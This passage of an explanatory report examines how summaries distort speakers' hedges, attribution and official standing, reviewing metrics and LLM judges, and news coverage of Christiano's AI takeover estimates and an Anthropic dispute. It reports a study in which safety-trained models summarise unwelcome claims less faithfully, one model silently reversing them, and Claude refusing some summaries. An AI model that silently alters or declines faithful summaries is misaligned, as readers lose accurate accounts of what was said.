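Experts did better still in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which compared models' summaries of the 100 medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Broad claims were not significantly more likely in the specialists' summaries than in the articles. The odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. However, specialists who write for other doctors have little reason to hype a result, and summaries from a university press office might have done less well.

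For a panel, the best human comparison would be an experienced minute-taker, who doesn't need to attract readers and has heard the speakers' tone of voice. None of these studies includes a minute-taker, so they can't show whether a model keeps a panelist's hedges better or worse than the person it might replace.

### Which hedges can a summary drop?

Some hedges are only politeness. When a moderator says, "I think we should maybe take one more question," she isn't in doubt, so a summary can say "The moderator took one more question" without losing anything that matters. But if a summary turns an engineer's "we might ship in spring" into "we will ship in spring", the engineer could reasonably complain. A useful test of whether a hedge matters is whether the speaker would object to the sentence without it.

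A summary doesn't need to keep every hedging word either. "I'd guess we might ship in spring" contains two hedges, and "she guessed that it would ship in spring" conveys much the same doubt with one. The judge that Belem and colleagues used compares the certainty of whole sentences, so it can accept such a change. A word count like the Japanese one would record a loss, so part of the drop in conversational hedges may be harmless.

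Some phrases are hard to summarize because they can be either real qualifications or just habits of speech. "I think the test misses a third of failures" might be a modest way to report a firm result or an admission that the speaker isn't sure. "Kind of" may be filler, or it may mean that something only partly works. A summarizer that has only the transcript can't use the speaker's tone of voice to tell which is meant. It should probably keep the hedge, since an unnecessary "she thought" adds only two words, and leaving it out can make an impression look like a finding.

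Keeping a hedge also seems to reduce a speaker's credibility only slightly. Peters and colleagues asked 432 people and the two models to rate scientific conclusions on a five-point scale, and hedged versions scored only 0.14 points lower for credibility than unqualified ones. In their written comments, people often objected to "might" as too vague but liked "the study suggests", which shows where the claim comes from. If a panel speaker cited early results, the summary should therefore keep "early results suggest" rather than replace it with "might". If the speaker said only "might", adding "early results" would invent evidence.

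### Hedges that the speaker never used

Models sometimes add doubt. If the regulator says developers must file incident reports from March and the summary reads "developers may have to file," a company could miss a legal duty. Du and colleagues found that only 1.3% to 2.2% of the findings that models kept became less certain. Belem and colleagues report much higher rates, including 25% of Claude Haiku 4.5's news rewrites. Their judge counts even slight differences between two sentences, while the clinical benchmark counts a change only when a finding moves to another of its five levels.

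A summarizer can also add doubt through its choice of verb. "The auditor claimed that the test is flawed" invites more disbelief than "the auditor showed that the test is flawed", though neither contains "may" or "perhaps". Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this to statements that contradict what they learned in training. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, they wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim, which was one the models would accept in the first document and a conflicting one in the second.

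All the models with safety or preference training reported the conflicting claims less faithfully. When simply asked for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 66.7% of them as written, 32.3 percentage points less than for claims it would accept. In some model families, the gap was wider for larger models. In Llama 3.1, it grew from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion.

Added hedges were only a small part of this. On documents about safety and social topics, Claude more often refused to write a summary, so the user at least knew something was missing. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of its summaries of such documents and weakened it in only 4.9%.

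Belem and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ordinary scientific findings and found that whether a model accepted a finding had little to do with whether it made the finding sound more or less certain. The results may differ because Zahraei and colleagues chose many claims that are plainly false or offensive, which safety training teaches models to resist. Most panel remarks are more like the ordinary findings. If a panelist does make a false claim, a summary can report it unchanged and add a separate, clearly marked note that it is wrong. Zahraei and colleagues count such a summary as faithful because the reader can still tell what the speaker said.

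## Can a reader still tell an official position from an opinion, a guess or hearsay?

A speaker can be sure of something without having the authority to commit anyone else to it. If the engineer on the invented panel says, "Speaking for myself, we will ship in spring," her sentence contains no hedge, but it isn't a company announcement.

Nobody seems to have measured how often summaries of keynotes or panels get a speaker's standing wrong. The closest evidence comes from chats with an AI assistant, annotated news articles and question-answering tests.

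### How speakers signal standing

The most obvious sign of an official position is the speaker's office, but people who hold an office don't always speak for it. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In the foundation's notice, *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board* (2026), the board's chair, Bret Taylor, spoke for the board when he said that Christiano would strengthen its oversight. Christiano spoke for himself in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

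Readers can tell the difference partly from where the texts appeared, one on the foundation's website and the other on Christiano's. His statement's title also includes the word "personal", and he writes "I" throughout. He separates the company's view from his own by reporting that OpenAI "has predicted" it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, then calling his own forecast "extremely uncertain". A summary that said "a board member predicts full automation within 18 months" would wrongly attribute OpenAI's forecast to him.

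Tense and mood also show whether something has been decided. "We have decided that developers must file reports" states a decision, while "we would want developers to file reports" states a preference. Speakers signal that they are passing on what others said with phrases such as "I've heard" or "the company told us". If a summary drops those phrases, hearsay looks like the speaker's own knowledge.

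### A disclaimer at the start of a talk

"Speaking for myself" covers everything the speaker says until she changes roles, but she won't repeat it in every sentence. Copying a remark from the twentieth minute into a summary therefore won't bring the disclaimer with it. A summary that rephrases the remark has to connect two distant passages to keep the disclaimer. If software has cut the transcript into chunks, the model may never process both passages together. Even if it does, it may treat the disclaimer as a formality, like thanking the organizers, because it isn't one of the talk's topics.

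A podcast from 16 November 2026 shows how easily a summary could blur a personal opinion with an official position. Patel (2026), the host, notes in his written introduction to *Paul Christiano* that Christiano is "speaking as a private citizen". His spoken introduction mentions Christiano's OpenAI board seat but not the disclaimer, and Christiano gives his estimate of the risk of an AI takeover a few paragraphs later. A summarizer that received only the opening of the transcript would get the board seat and the estimate without the disclaimer.

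The news headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), identifies the speaker by his office, and the line beneath it says that he spoke as a private citizen. Anyone who shares only the headline leaves out that disclaimer.

### Who is committed to a claim?

Linguists have developed ways to record who vouches for what. In *FactBank* (2009), Saurí and Pustejovsky labelled events in news articles by how certain each source was that they had happened. One source can also report what another believes, as when a moderator says that the regulator believes the safety test is reliable. If a summary reports this in full, the commitments are as follows:

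| Claim | Summary's narrator | Moderator | Regulator, according to the moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moderator said this | Committed | | |
| The regulator believes the test is reliable | Not committed | Committed | |
| The test is reliable | Not committed | Not committed | Committed |

If a moderator says that the regulator believes a test is reliable, shortening this to "The regulator believes the test is reliable" presents the regulator's belief as fact, though only the moderator has described it. Shortening it further to "The test is reliable" presents the test's reliability as fact. Neither version names the wrong person, so a check for misattribution could miss both errors.

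The choice of verb can also commit a speaker to something indirectly. A moderator who asks, "Did the regulator know that the test was flawed?" seems to accept that it was flawed, but not if she asks whether the regulator *thought* so. For *The CommitmentBank*, De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser (2019) collected 1,200 passages with this kind of structure from news, fiction and telephone conversations, and had people rate how committed the speaker was to the embedded claim. The ratings depended on the context as well as the verb.

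The verb a summarizer uses to report speech can imply that the speaker is right. "She noted that the test is flawed" and "she acknowledged that the test is flawed" both imply that it is, whereas "she said" does not.

### Viewpoint distortion

Viewpoint distortion occurs when a summary removes the outermost layer of attribution and states what a speaker said as fact in the narrator's voice. Ramnath and colleagues found it in about 40 of their 192 summaries (20.8%). It usually affected one sentence, often near the beginning. In one example, a user complains of not having time for long television series, and the summary reports the lack of time as a fact. In another, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary says it began looking, although the transcript can't show whether it did.

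The researchers call this error subjective and don't count it as a hallucination. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, for example, a conversation between a bank and its customer. If a customer says that she reported a stolen card on Monday, the bank may need to know whether she did. A summary that reads "the customer reported the card on Monday" instead of "the customer said she had reported it" presents her claim as fact.

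Other lists of summary errors generally have no such category. Their test is whether the source supports a sentence, and a transcript in which Serena promises to finish by Friday arguably supports "Serena will finish by Friday". This leniency is reasonable because people who open a document called "Meeting summary" know that it reports what others said. Repeating "she said" in every sentence would be tiresome, and routine details such as the date of the next meeting don't need a named speaker.

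A sentence copied from a summary into an email loses the document's title. Panelists also contradict one another more than colleagues arranging a meeting do. If a researcher says the test misses a third of failures and an engineer says it works well, a summary without reporting verbs must either contradict itself or give only one of the claims.

The 20.8% figure, like the study's misattribution rate, may not hold for panels. A model might write "said" more often when it has to distinguish several named speakers. Studies of AI answers about the news count a related fault, presenting opinion as fact.

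### Do models separate belief from fact?

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 language models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks whether he holds it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false, but models often corrected false beliefs instead of acknowledging that the user held them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones.

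The newer models in the test scored 95% on false beliefs held by a third person, as in "Mary believes that...", and 62.6% on those the user stated in the first person. Summarizing a panel is closer to the third-person version, so the results are less worrying for summaries than the title suggests. The tested models are also old by now.

The test shows only that a model can separate belief from fact when asked to, whereas a request for a summary doesn't draw attention to the distinction. Du and colleagues found a similar gap with medical findings, where a model often recognized the level of certainty when asked but failed to keep it in a summary.

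### Paul Christiano at the Hinton Lectures

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, in a series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. He opened with the claim he considered most important, and Wells (2026) quotes the opening at length in *Driverless*. Looking three years ahead, Christiano said, "I think there is a high risk of an AI takeover." He defined a takeover as AI systems with their own goals being in control, with humans unable to stop them.

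The "I think" in that sentence shows whose judgment this is, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. Christiano said the "high risk" was hard to quantify, though he thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers moved as fast as possible. He hoped government action would lower it.

He held several offices at the time. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists him as a senior adviser at a US government standards agency, the head of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and OpenAI's safety committee. Its headline mentions only the board seat. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, labels his quotations "formerly of OpenAI" and doesn't mention the seat. Both labels are true, but the first suggests he is an OpenAI insider, while the second suggests he has left.

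Reports of another remark from the first lecture left out more of its qualifications. Wells and Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, both quote Christiano as saying "I think" before he told most of the audience that "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Gibbs's headline drops "I think", though it attributes the warning to an OpenAI board member. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, starts the quotation after "I think", and Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, repeats Dellinger's shorter version. Wilkins also opens with a coin toss over "the next year or so", which changes the three years to one, and includes the condition about moving as fast as possible only in a later quotation.

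Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim than the remark he quotes. The most likely cause of death can still have less than a 50% chance, because heart disease, cancer and all the other causes make up the rest.

These are news headlines and openings, not AI summaries, but the same choices would arise in a language model's one-sentence summary of the lecture.

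| One-sentence summary | Is it fair? |
|---|---|
| "Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said he thinks the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high." | Yes. It gives the office without suggesting that he spoke for the board. |
| "An OpenAI board member warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years." | Accurate but incomplete. Readers may think that the board shares the view. |
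| "AI poses a high risk of takeover within three years." | No. His judgment has become the narrator's. |
| "Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 50%." | No. It drops the condition and makes a rough comparison look exact. |
| "OpenAI expects an AI takeover within three years." | No. It turns one person's view into the company's, and a risk into a prediction. |

The disclaimer that he spoke as a private citizen comes from the podcast, so the summary of the lecture shouldn't include it unless he also said so in the lecture. The summary also shouldn't include numbers from other occasions without dating them. In September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he had put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and described the figures as "subjective beliefs" rather than the output of a model. On the podcast, he said that the risk over the next year looked "more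 like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was giving a rough size, which the headline shortened to "about 10%".

The office is still relevant when a view is labelled as personal. On the forum LessWrong, commenters discussing his September statement debated whether becoming a director had softened his tone. A reader can consider that possibility only if the summary mentions the board seat.

### Axios, Anthropic and Dario Amodei

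On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published a report on attitudes to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X the same day. The main statements differ greatly in official standing.

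| Statement | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority | Some Anthropic employees, according to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions | Personal views, reported by others |
| Amodei has often argued publicly for human control, and Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight | An Anthropic spokesperson | Official company statement |
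| Where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI | Amodei, in a February interview | His own view, on the record |
| People should not "surrender human free will" to AI | Amodei, on X | His own view, on the record |
| The handover view is extremely common in AI safety circles | Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive | His impression of the field, not of Anthropic in particular |
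| The report stands | An Axios spokesperson, quoted by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* | Official position of the news site |

The first row has the same structure as the linguists' nested example, with an extra layer. Axios reports that its sources say that some employees think something. The article attributes the view in several ways. Its page title refers to an "Anthropic vision", its opening sentence to "a common view inside Anthropic", and a later passage to a consensus among "some employees". A summarizer could use any of these, and each suggests a different number of people.

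The article's opening describes the view inside Anthropic as handing over "some decision-making power", and it attributes to critics the claim that this could lead to forfeiting free will. Amodei rejects the "free will" wording in his reply, but he also addresses something closer to the reported view. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and described his view of letting AI complete specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as "mixed". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports the same distinction.

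Some retellings changed what people had said. Castro writes that some people at Anthropic believe AI "could eventually assume" human decision-making, which omits the "should" that made the view controversial. The news agency AFP wrote that Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and order humans around. In Mills's longer quotation, Amodei was talking about research groups, in which an AI might take the professor's place.

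The Straits Times ran an AFP story as *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), under a three-point summary labelled "AI generated". The summary correctly attributes the denial to Amodei and keeps the "may" in his remark that AI might need limits on improving itself. But it says he "warned" of this, while the article says he "acknowledged" it. It also includes his description of a claim as absurd but leaves out that Axios reported the claim.

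The summary also says that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. The article says 90% of that month's *contributions* to the codebase, which is much less code. The article also attributes the figure to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, a formal document in which false statements have legal consequences. The summary leaves out the filing, so one of the most official statements in the story looks like an ordinary remark. One summary can't show how common such changes are.

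A fair short summary of the dispute could be: "Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent AI. Amodei said he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on automating specific tasks. Axios stands by its report." If there is room for only one sentence, "Amodei said he does not believe that people should surrender free will to AI" would be a fair account of his reply, though not of the whole dispute.

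"Anthropic wants people to surrender free will to AI" would be unfair because it presents some employees' reported views, in their critics' words, as company policy. "Amodei denied that any Anthropic employees hold this view" would be unfair to Axios because the quoted parts of his reply are about his own beliefs. "Amodei has always opposed giving AI control" leaves out the February interview, and "Amodei reversed his position" assumes that his earlier remarks were about governing society. The two sides disagree about whether they were, so a summary should quote the remarks with their dates and leave that question open.

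## Can automatic checks catch these errors?

Checking a summary by hand is slow, so developers often rely on programs that score faithfulness. Scores from the older kinds of program barely change when a summary swaps a name or drops a "may". LLM judges are better at detecting wrong names, but in a test on short chats they did little better than guessing when a summary had changed what a speaker meant.

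### Word overlap and similarity of meaning

ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text, usually a summary that a person wrote. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If the reference has *R* pairs, the summary has *S* pairs and they share *M* of them, a common version of the score is

ROUGE-2 = 2*M* / (*R* + *S*).

The invented panel's summary includes the sentence "A researcher said early results suggest that the test misses about a third of failures." With this sentence as the reference, ROUGE-2 compares its 14 pairs of adjacent words with those in another version. Changing "A researcher" to "The moderator" breaks two pairs, so the faulty sentence scores 24/28, or 0.86. Deleting "early results suggest" leaves 11 pairs, ten of which are in the reference, for a score of 20/25, or 0.80. The accurate paraphrase "According to preliminary findings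 from a researcher, roughly one in three failures slips past the test" scores 0.14, because it shares only the pairs "a researcher" and "the test" with the reference. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, gives the full panel summary a perfect score even when the speakers are swapped, because it still contains the same fifty words.

BERTScore allows for paraphrase. It uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It then matches each word in the summary with the most similar word in the source and averages the similarities to get the precision. Matching in the opposite direction gives the recall, and the final score combines the two. If a summary swaps two speakers, both names still have close matches in the source. If it drops a "may", only one word in the source lacks a close match, which hardly changes the average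 in a long text.

The toy debate about office spending by Cunningham and colleagues shows how the two scores behave.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Honest paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Compared with the faithful summary, swapping the opinions lowers the ordinary BERTScore by 0.07, while rewording them accurately lowers it by 0.17. A developer who used this score to choose between two systems would therefore pick one that swaps people's opinions over one that rewords them accurately.

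In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein and colleagues compared such scores with the errors people had found in 35 real meeting summaries written by LED, an older model. A useful score should fall when a summary refers to the wrong participant, giving a clearly negative correlation. The correlation was −0.07 for ROUGE-1 and 0.09 for BERTScore. Only four of the 35 summaries had this error, so the estimates are very uncertain, but they give no sign that either score detects it. ROUGE-1 did tend to fall when a summary left out important information (a correlation of −0.40).

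Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, had the strongest correlation with wrong references, at 0.44. Kirstein and colleagues conclude that summaries with this error get better perplexity scores. But lower perplexity is better, so unless the researchers reversed the scale, a positive correlation would mean that these summaries score worse.

### Does the source support the sentence?

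Entailment programs look for contradictions and unsupported statements instead of similar wording. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) defines a claim that a program extracts from a text as entailed if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. By that standard, "the test misses a third of failures" doesn't follow from "early results suggest that the test misses a third of failures", and "the moderator said so" doesn't follow from "the researcher said so". A perfect entailment program would therefore catch both the dropped hedge and the swapped speaker.

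Even a perfect checker would miss two other errors. If the regulator announced that developers must file reports, a summary saying they may have to would pass, because the weaker claim is also true. A summary that leaves out the auditor's objection would pass too, because the program checks only what the summary includes. The 2025 paper has a separate test for omissions, called coverage, which checks whether the claims capture all the verifiable information in the source.

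Actual programs are far from perfect, and they may be particularly weak on words such as "might" and "probably". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 language models on what follows from sentences containing such words. Most models favoured one answer, "yes" or "no", regardless of the type of inference. A checker that favoured "yes" would miss many dropped hedges, and one that favoured "no" would reject faithful sentences.

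Many entailment programs also can't process a whole transcript. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a workaround from earlier research:

1. For each sentence in the summary, find the most similar passages in the source.
2. Score the sentence against each passage and keep the highest score.
3. Average the scores of all the sentences.

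Checking each summary sentence against the most similar passage in the transcript could work badly for a panel. For "the engineer said the product might ship in spring", that passage is her remark about spring, so the check could miss the disclaimer she gave twenty minutes earlier. Averaging the sentence scores also hides isolated errors. If each sentence is scored from 0 to 1, a wrong name in one of 20 sentences can lower the summary's score by at most 0.05.

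Harmless changes can move the scores too. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit summaries of science fiction stories, human-rights judgments and computer-science papers in seven ways meant to keep them accurate, such as simplifying them or swapping in synonyms. All six scores they tested changed to some degree. MiniCheck, one of the steadiest, still had trouble with equivalent negations, which would include changing "the test is unreliable" to "the test is not reliable". The scores were also less dependable for sentences that resembled many parts of the source, and a panel on a single topic would produce many of these. The researchers planted no errors, so their results show how easily the scores raise false alarms but not how many real errors they miss.

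### Questions about the summary

To compute a question-answering score, a program writes questions from the summary, answers them from the source and checks whether those answers match the summary. In some versions, the program also writes questions from the source, which can reveal omissions.

The errors such a score detects depend on the questions used. "Who said that the test misses a third of failures?" would reveal a swapped name, but "What share of failures does the test miss?" would not, because its answer is the same whoever said it. That answer is also the same with or without "early results suggest", so a dropped hedge would go unnoticed unless a question covered how sure the researcher was. QuestEval, a score of this kind, had a correlation of 0.16 with wrong references in the LED summaries, which again is no sign that it detects them.

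*PlainQAFact* (2025) reports much better results for a newer score on plain-language medical summaries. The researchers created faulty summaries by replacing terms with others from a medical database. The score had an AUC of 90.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen sound summary would score higher than a randomly chosen faulty one about nine times in ten. But a term from a database may not occur in the source at all, which makes it easier to spot than a swap of two panelists' names, which are both in the transcript, often close together.

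### Checking one claim at a time

A summary sentence can contain several claims, so some systems split it into the smallest statements they can and check each one separately. A claim credited to the wrong speaker should then fail even if the rest of the sentence is right. But splitting can remove the attribution or the hedge. If "a researcher said early results suggest that the test misses a third of failures" becomes "the test misses a third of failures", the checker can't test whether the summary kept the hedge.

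*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) adds automatic checks on how text is split into claims. They look for claims that still contain more than one assertion, claims that repeat each other, and names, dates or numbers that have disappeared. None of them looks for hedges. The check for names requires only that each name appear in at least one claim, so it would pass a set of claims in which two speakers' statements had been swapped.

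The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treat "X says Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculation. That is the right rule for a panel, but the instructions also allow at most one embedded clause per claim. "The moderator said that the regulator believes that the test is reliable" has two, so a program that followed the limit strictly would have to remove one attribution, possibly the moderator's. The instructions are for checking claims against sources such as Wikipedia, where it matters less who passed on a belief.

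Splitting may not be worth the extra time and cost either. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting multiplied both by two to four, but made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy as a fact-checker and had mixed effects on smaller specialized programs.

### Scoring each speaker separately

Cunningham and colleagues developed their speaker-by-speaker score because the usual scores don't measure attribution. As in their parliamentary study, a language model extracts what the summary attributes to each person, and BERTScore compares the extract with the original speech. If the summary attributes John's opinion to Paul, the extract for John will conflict with what John said.

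In the toy debate, the paraphrase scores only slightly higher than the swap (0.56 against 0.50), partly because the published score is an average across speakers. When the summary leaves out Ringo, he scores 0, and if John and Paul keep the faithful summary's 0.77, the average is the published 0.51. Similarly, if Ringo keeps 0.77 when the summary swaps John's and Paul's opinions, John and Paul must score about 0.37 each. The gap between 0.37 and 0.56 is easier to notice, so individual scores are more useful than the average for finding errors. In a debate with 25 speeches, a swap like this would lower the average by only about 0.03.

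The other reason is that the last step still uses BERTScore. John and Paul hold opposite views, but both talk about spending money on the proposal, which presumably explains why the swapped opinions don't score close to 0. Dropping a "may" would change the score as little as before. The method makes BERTScore sensitive to who said something, but not to how sure they were or whether they spoke officially.

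To validate the extraction step, Cunningham and colleagues had four language models extract the contributions for 147 speeches from seven summaries. The resulting scores correlated at between 0.74 and 0.86 for every pair of models. Three experts then checked the chosen model's extracts for 30 speakers and judged them accurate and complete 96% of the time. These tests don't quite support the paper's conclusion that differences in the scores come from the summaries and not from the evaluation, because nobody compared the final scores with people's judgments of how fairly a summary had treated each speaker. The method is better suited to comparing thousands of speeches, as in the parliamentary study, than to deciding whether one sentence is wrong.

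### How well do LLM judges do?

An LLM judge can check a summary against the conversation for a particular kind of error. Ramnath and colleagues tested four LLM judges on the 192 chat summaries in *DIAL-SUMMER*, in which people had already marked the errors. For each kind of error, they gave the judge a definition and examples and asked about every sentence in the summary. They ran each test five times and combined the answers.

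The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries that the judge flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. If 20 of 200 summaries have swapped speakers, a program that never flags anything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% and 100%. Random guessing also gives 50%.

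| Error | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Qwen2.5 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Missed turn | 82.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Invented conversation | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |

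The two strongest judges scored about 71% and 73% on misattribution. At most 46 of the summaries had this error, so the difference between the scores means little. Suppose a judge at this level flags 72% of faulty summaries and passes 72% of sound ones, and 11 of 100 panel summaries credit someone wrongly. It would flag about eight of the 11 faulty summaries and 25 of the 89 sound ones. An editor would catch most of the errors, but about three out of four warnings would be false.

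All four judges were close to chance on changed meaning, the category that includes exaggeration. Ramnath and colleagues suspect the models accept changes that the annotators, who were fairly strict, rejected. The category also covers plain substitutions, so the result doesn't directly measure how well judges detect dropped hedges.

The judges differed most on missed turns and viewpoint distortion. On viewpoint distortion, Claude's balanced accuracy was 76.1% for single sentences but only 56.8% for whole summaries. False alarms probably explain the drop, since a summary counts as faulty if even one sentence is flagged. A judge that wrongly flags 20% of sound sentences will flag 59% of sound four-sentence summaries and almost every sound 20-sentence summary. For long panel summaries, a judge should therefore flag the doubtful sentences instead of giving a single verdict.

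Asking about errors in general worked less well. When asked only to find contradictions and unsupported content, GPT-5 scored 66.1% and Claude 65.4%. Giving them the study's full list of such errors raised their scores to 67.2% and 68.4%. Ramnath and colleagues didn't check the judges' explanations, so the judges may have flagged some errors correctly but for the wrong reasons.

The judge that Khairy and colleagues used on answers about real meetings appears much better, since it caught nearly all the planted speaker swaps. But that result doesn't show how often it raises false alarms, and a swap planted in an otherwise correct answer may be easier to spot than one a model makes by itself. The judges in the *DIAL-SUMMER* test date from 2024 and 2025, so the best current models may well do better.

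### Asking about certainty and attribution directly

A checklist replaces one broad question about faithfulness with many narrow ones. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write such a checklist from a description of the task. For summaries, it produced 30 questions. About ten concern certainty, such as whether the summary omits words like "may" or "suggests", or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. Five concern attribution, but two of those are identical. None covers whether a speaker was giving an official position, although a question about missing qualifications might catch a dropped disclaimer.

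The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. A small program, trained on English texts that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, then turns the scores into a verdict. The researchers tested the method in other languages on news summaries and on answers that a model had written from retrieved documents. The table shows the balanced accuracy of a large Qwen model, measured against people's verdicts.

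| Method | News summaries (%) | Answers from documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 70.1 | 76.7 |
| Instructions written for human raters | 71.6 | 78.0 |
| Checklist, with the judge giving the verdict | 74.3 | 77.2 |
| Checklist, with the trained program giving the verdict | 74.9 | 81.6 |

For summaries, most of the improvement came from the checklist questions, but for answers most of it came from training the program on human verdicts. The improvement also depends on the model, and with gpt-oss-120b the checklist and the trained program raised the average by only about 0.3 points on either kind of text. On summaries, that model did about as well with one direct question as the Qwen model did with the checklist.

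These figures measure agreement on whether a whole text is faithful. They don't show whether the questions about hedges find dropped hedges, or whether the questions about attribution find wrong names. News stories also have fewer speakers than panels. Still, a checklist can show an editor which question a summary failed.

A judge's instructions also determine which errors it ignores. In their study of claims that contradict a model's training, Zahraei and colleagues told the judge to call a summary faithful only if the claim kept its "epistemic strength", and they used a separate label for added hedging. The same instructions allow a summary to leave out the names of institutions, which made sense because the study asked whether the summary preserved the claim itself. But a judge with those instructions might pass a panel summary that never said whose claim it was. The certainty judge that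 Belem and colleagues used checks even less, because it only compares how sure two texts sound.

### What would a sound test need?

Human labels are a less reliable standard for testing automatic checks than they may seem. Most collections of summaries have one human label per summary, and a single unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people follow that rule. They had five language models score every sentence in four collections, then compared the human labels with each summary's average and lowest sentence scores. The human labels were closer to the average for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five models in the other two. People apparently tend to accept a summary if most of it is right.

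The researchers also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the sources and found 61 unfaithful, with errors that included overstatement and wrong attribution. An automatic check can therefore agree closely with human labels by being equally lenient. Labelling each sentence separately doesn't prevent such mistakes. In two other collections, including TofuEval, people had done this but still accepted some sentences that contained unsupported claims.

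A better test would start with correct panel summaries and change one thing at a time, so that everyone knew where the error was. Applied to the invented panel, it might include these versions:

| Change to the correct summary | What the check should report |
|---|---|
| Honest paraphrase | No error |
| Researcher and moderator trade places | Two statements with the wrong speaker |
| "Early results suggest" disappears | Certainty too high |
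| "Must file" becomes "may have to file" | Certainty too low |
| "Speaking for herself" disappears | Personal remark may look official |
| Moderator's sentence disappears | One speaker missing |

The paraphrase measures false alarms. Leaving out the moderator needs a separate omission score, as in the test on hospital documents. Speaker-aware transcript scores such as cpWER can't be used here because they compare texts word for word. The test should also include errors that summarizers made without being told to, in case planted errors are easier to find. The judge should come from a different model family than the summarizer, since judges may rate their own model's writing more highly.

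Several people would need to rate each sentence, especially for hedges. The four trained annotators in *What's under the hood* agreed well on how serious wrong references were (0.85, where 1 is perfect), but the people who compared the certainty of texts for Belem and colleagues agreed much less (about 0.25). One careful rater may be enough to confirm that a name is wrong, but several people should judge whether a summary sounds too sure, and their answers should be averaged.

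The test would also have to be fairly large. With 100 planted errors of one kind, a measured detection rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

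## What happens when another AI system relies on the summary?

An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) often acts on a sentence in a summary without checking it, whereas a person who doubts the sentence can ask the speaker or check the recording. The studies below used chats with an assistant, customer-service conversations, office tasks and coding sessions rather than meetings or panels, but the notes in them also lose names, hedges and official standing.

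### How an agent's history becomes notes

The context window is the amount of text a language model can process at once. An agent fills it with the user's messages, tool results, documents and its own reasoning, so agent software has to shorten this history.

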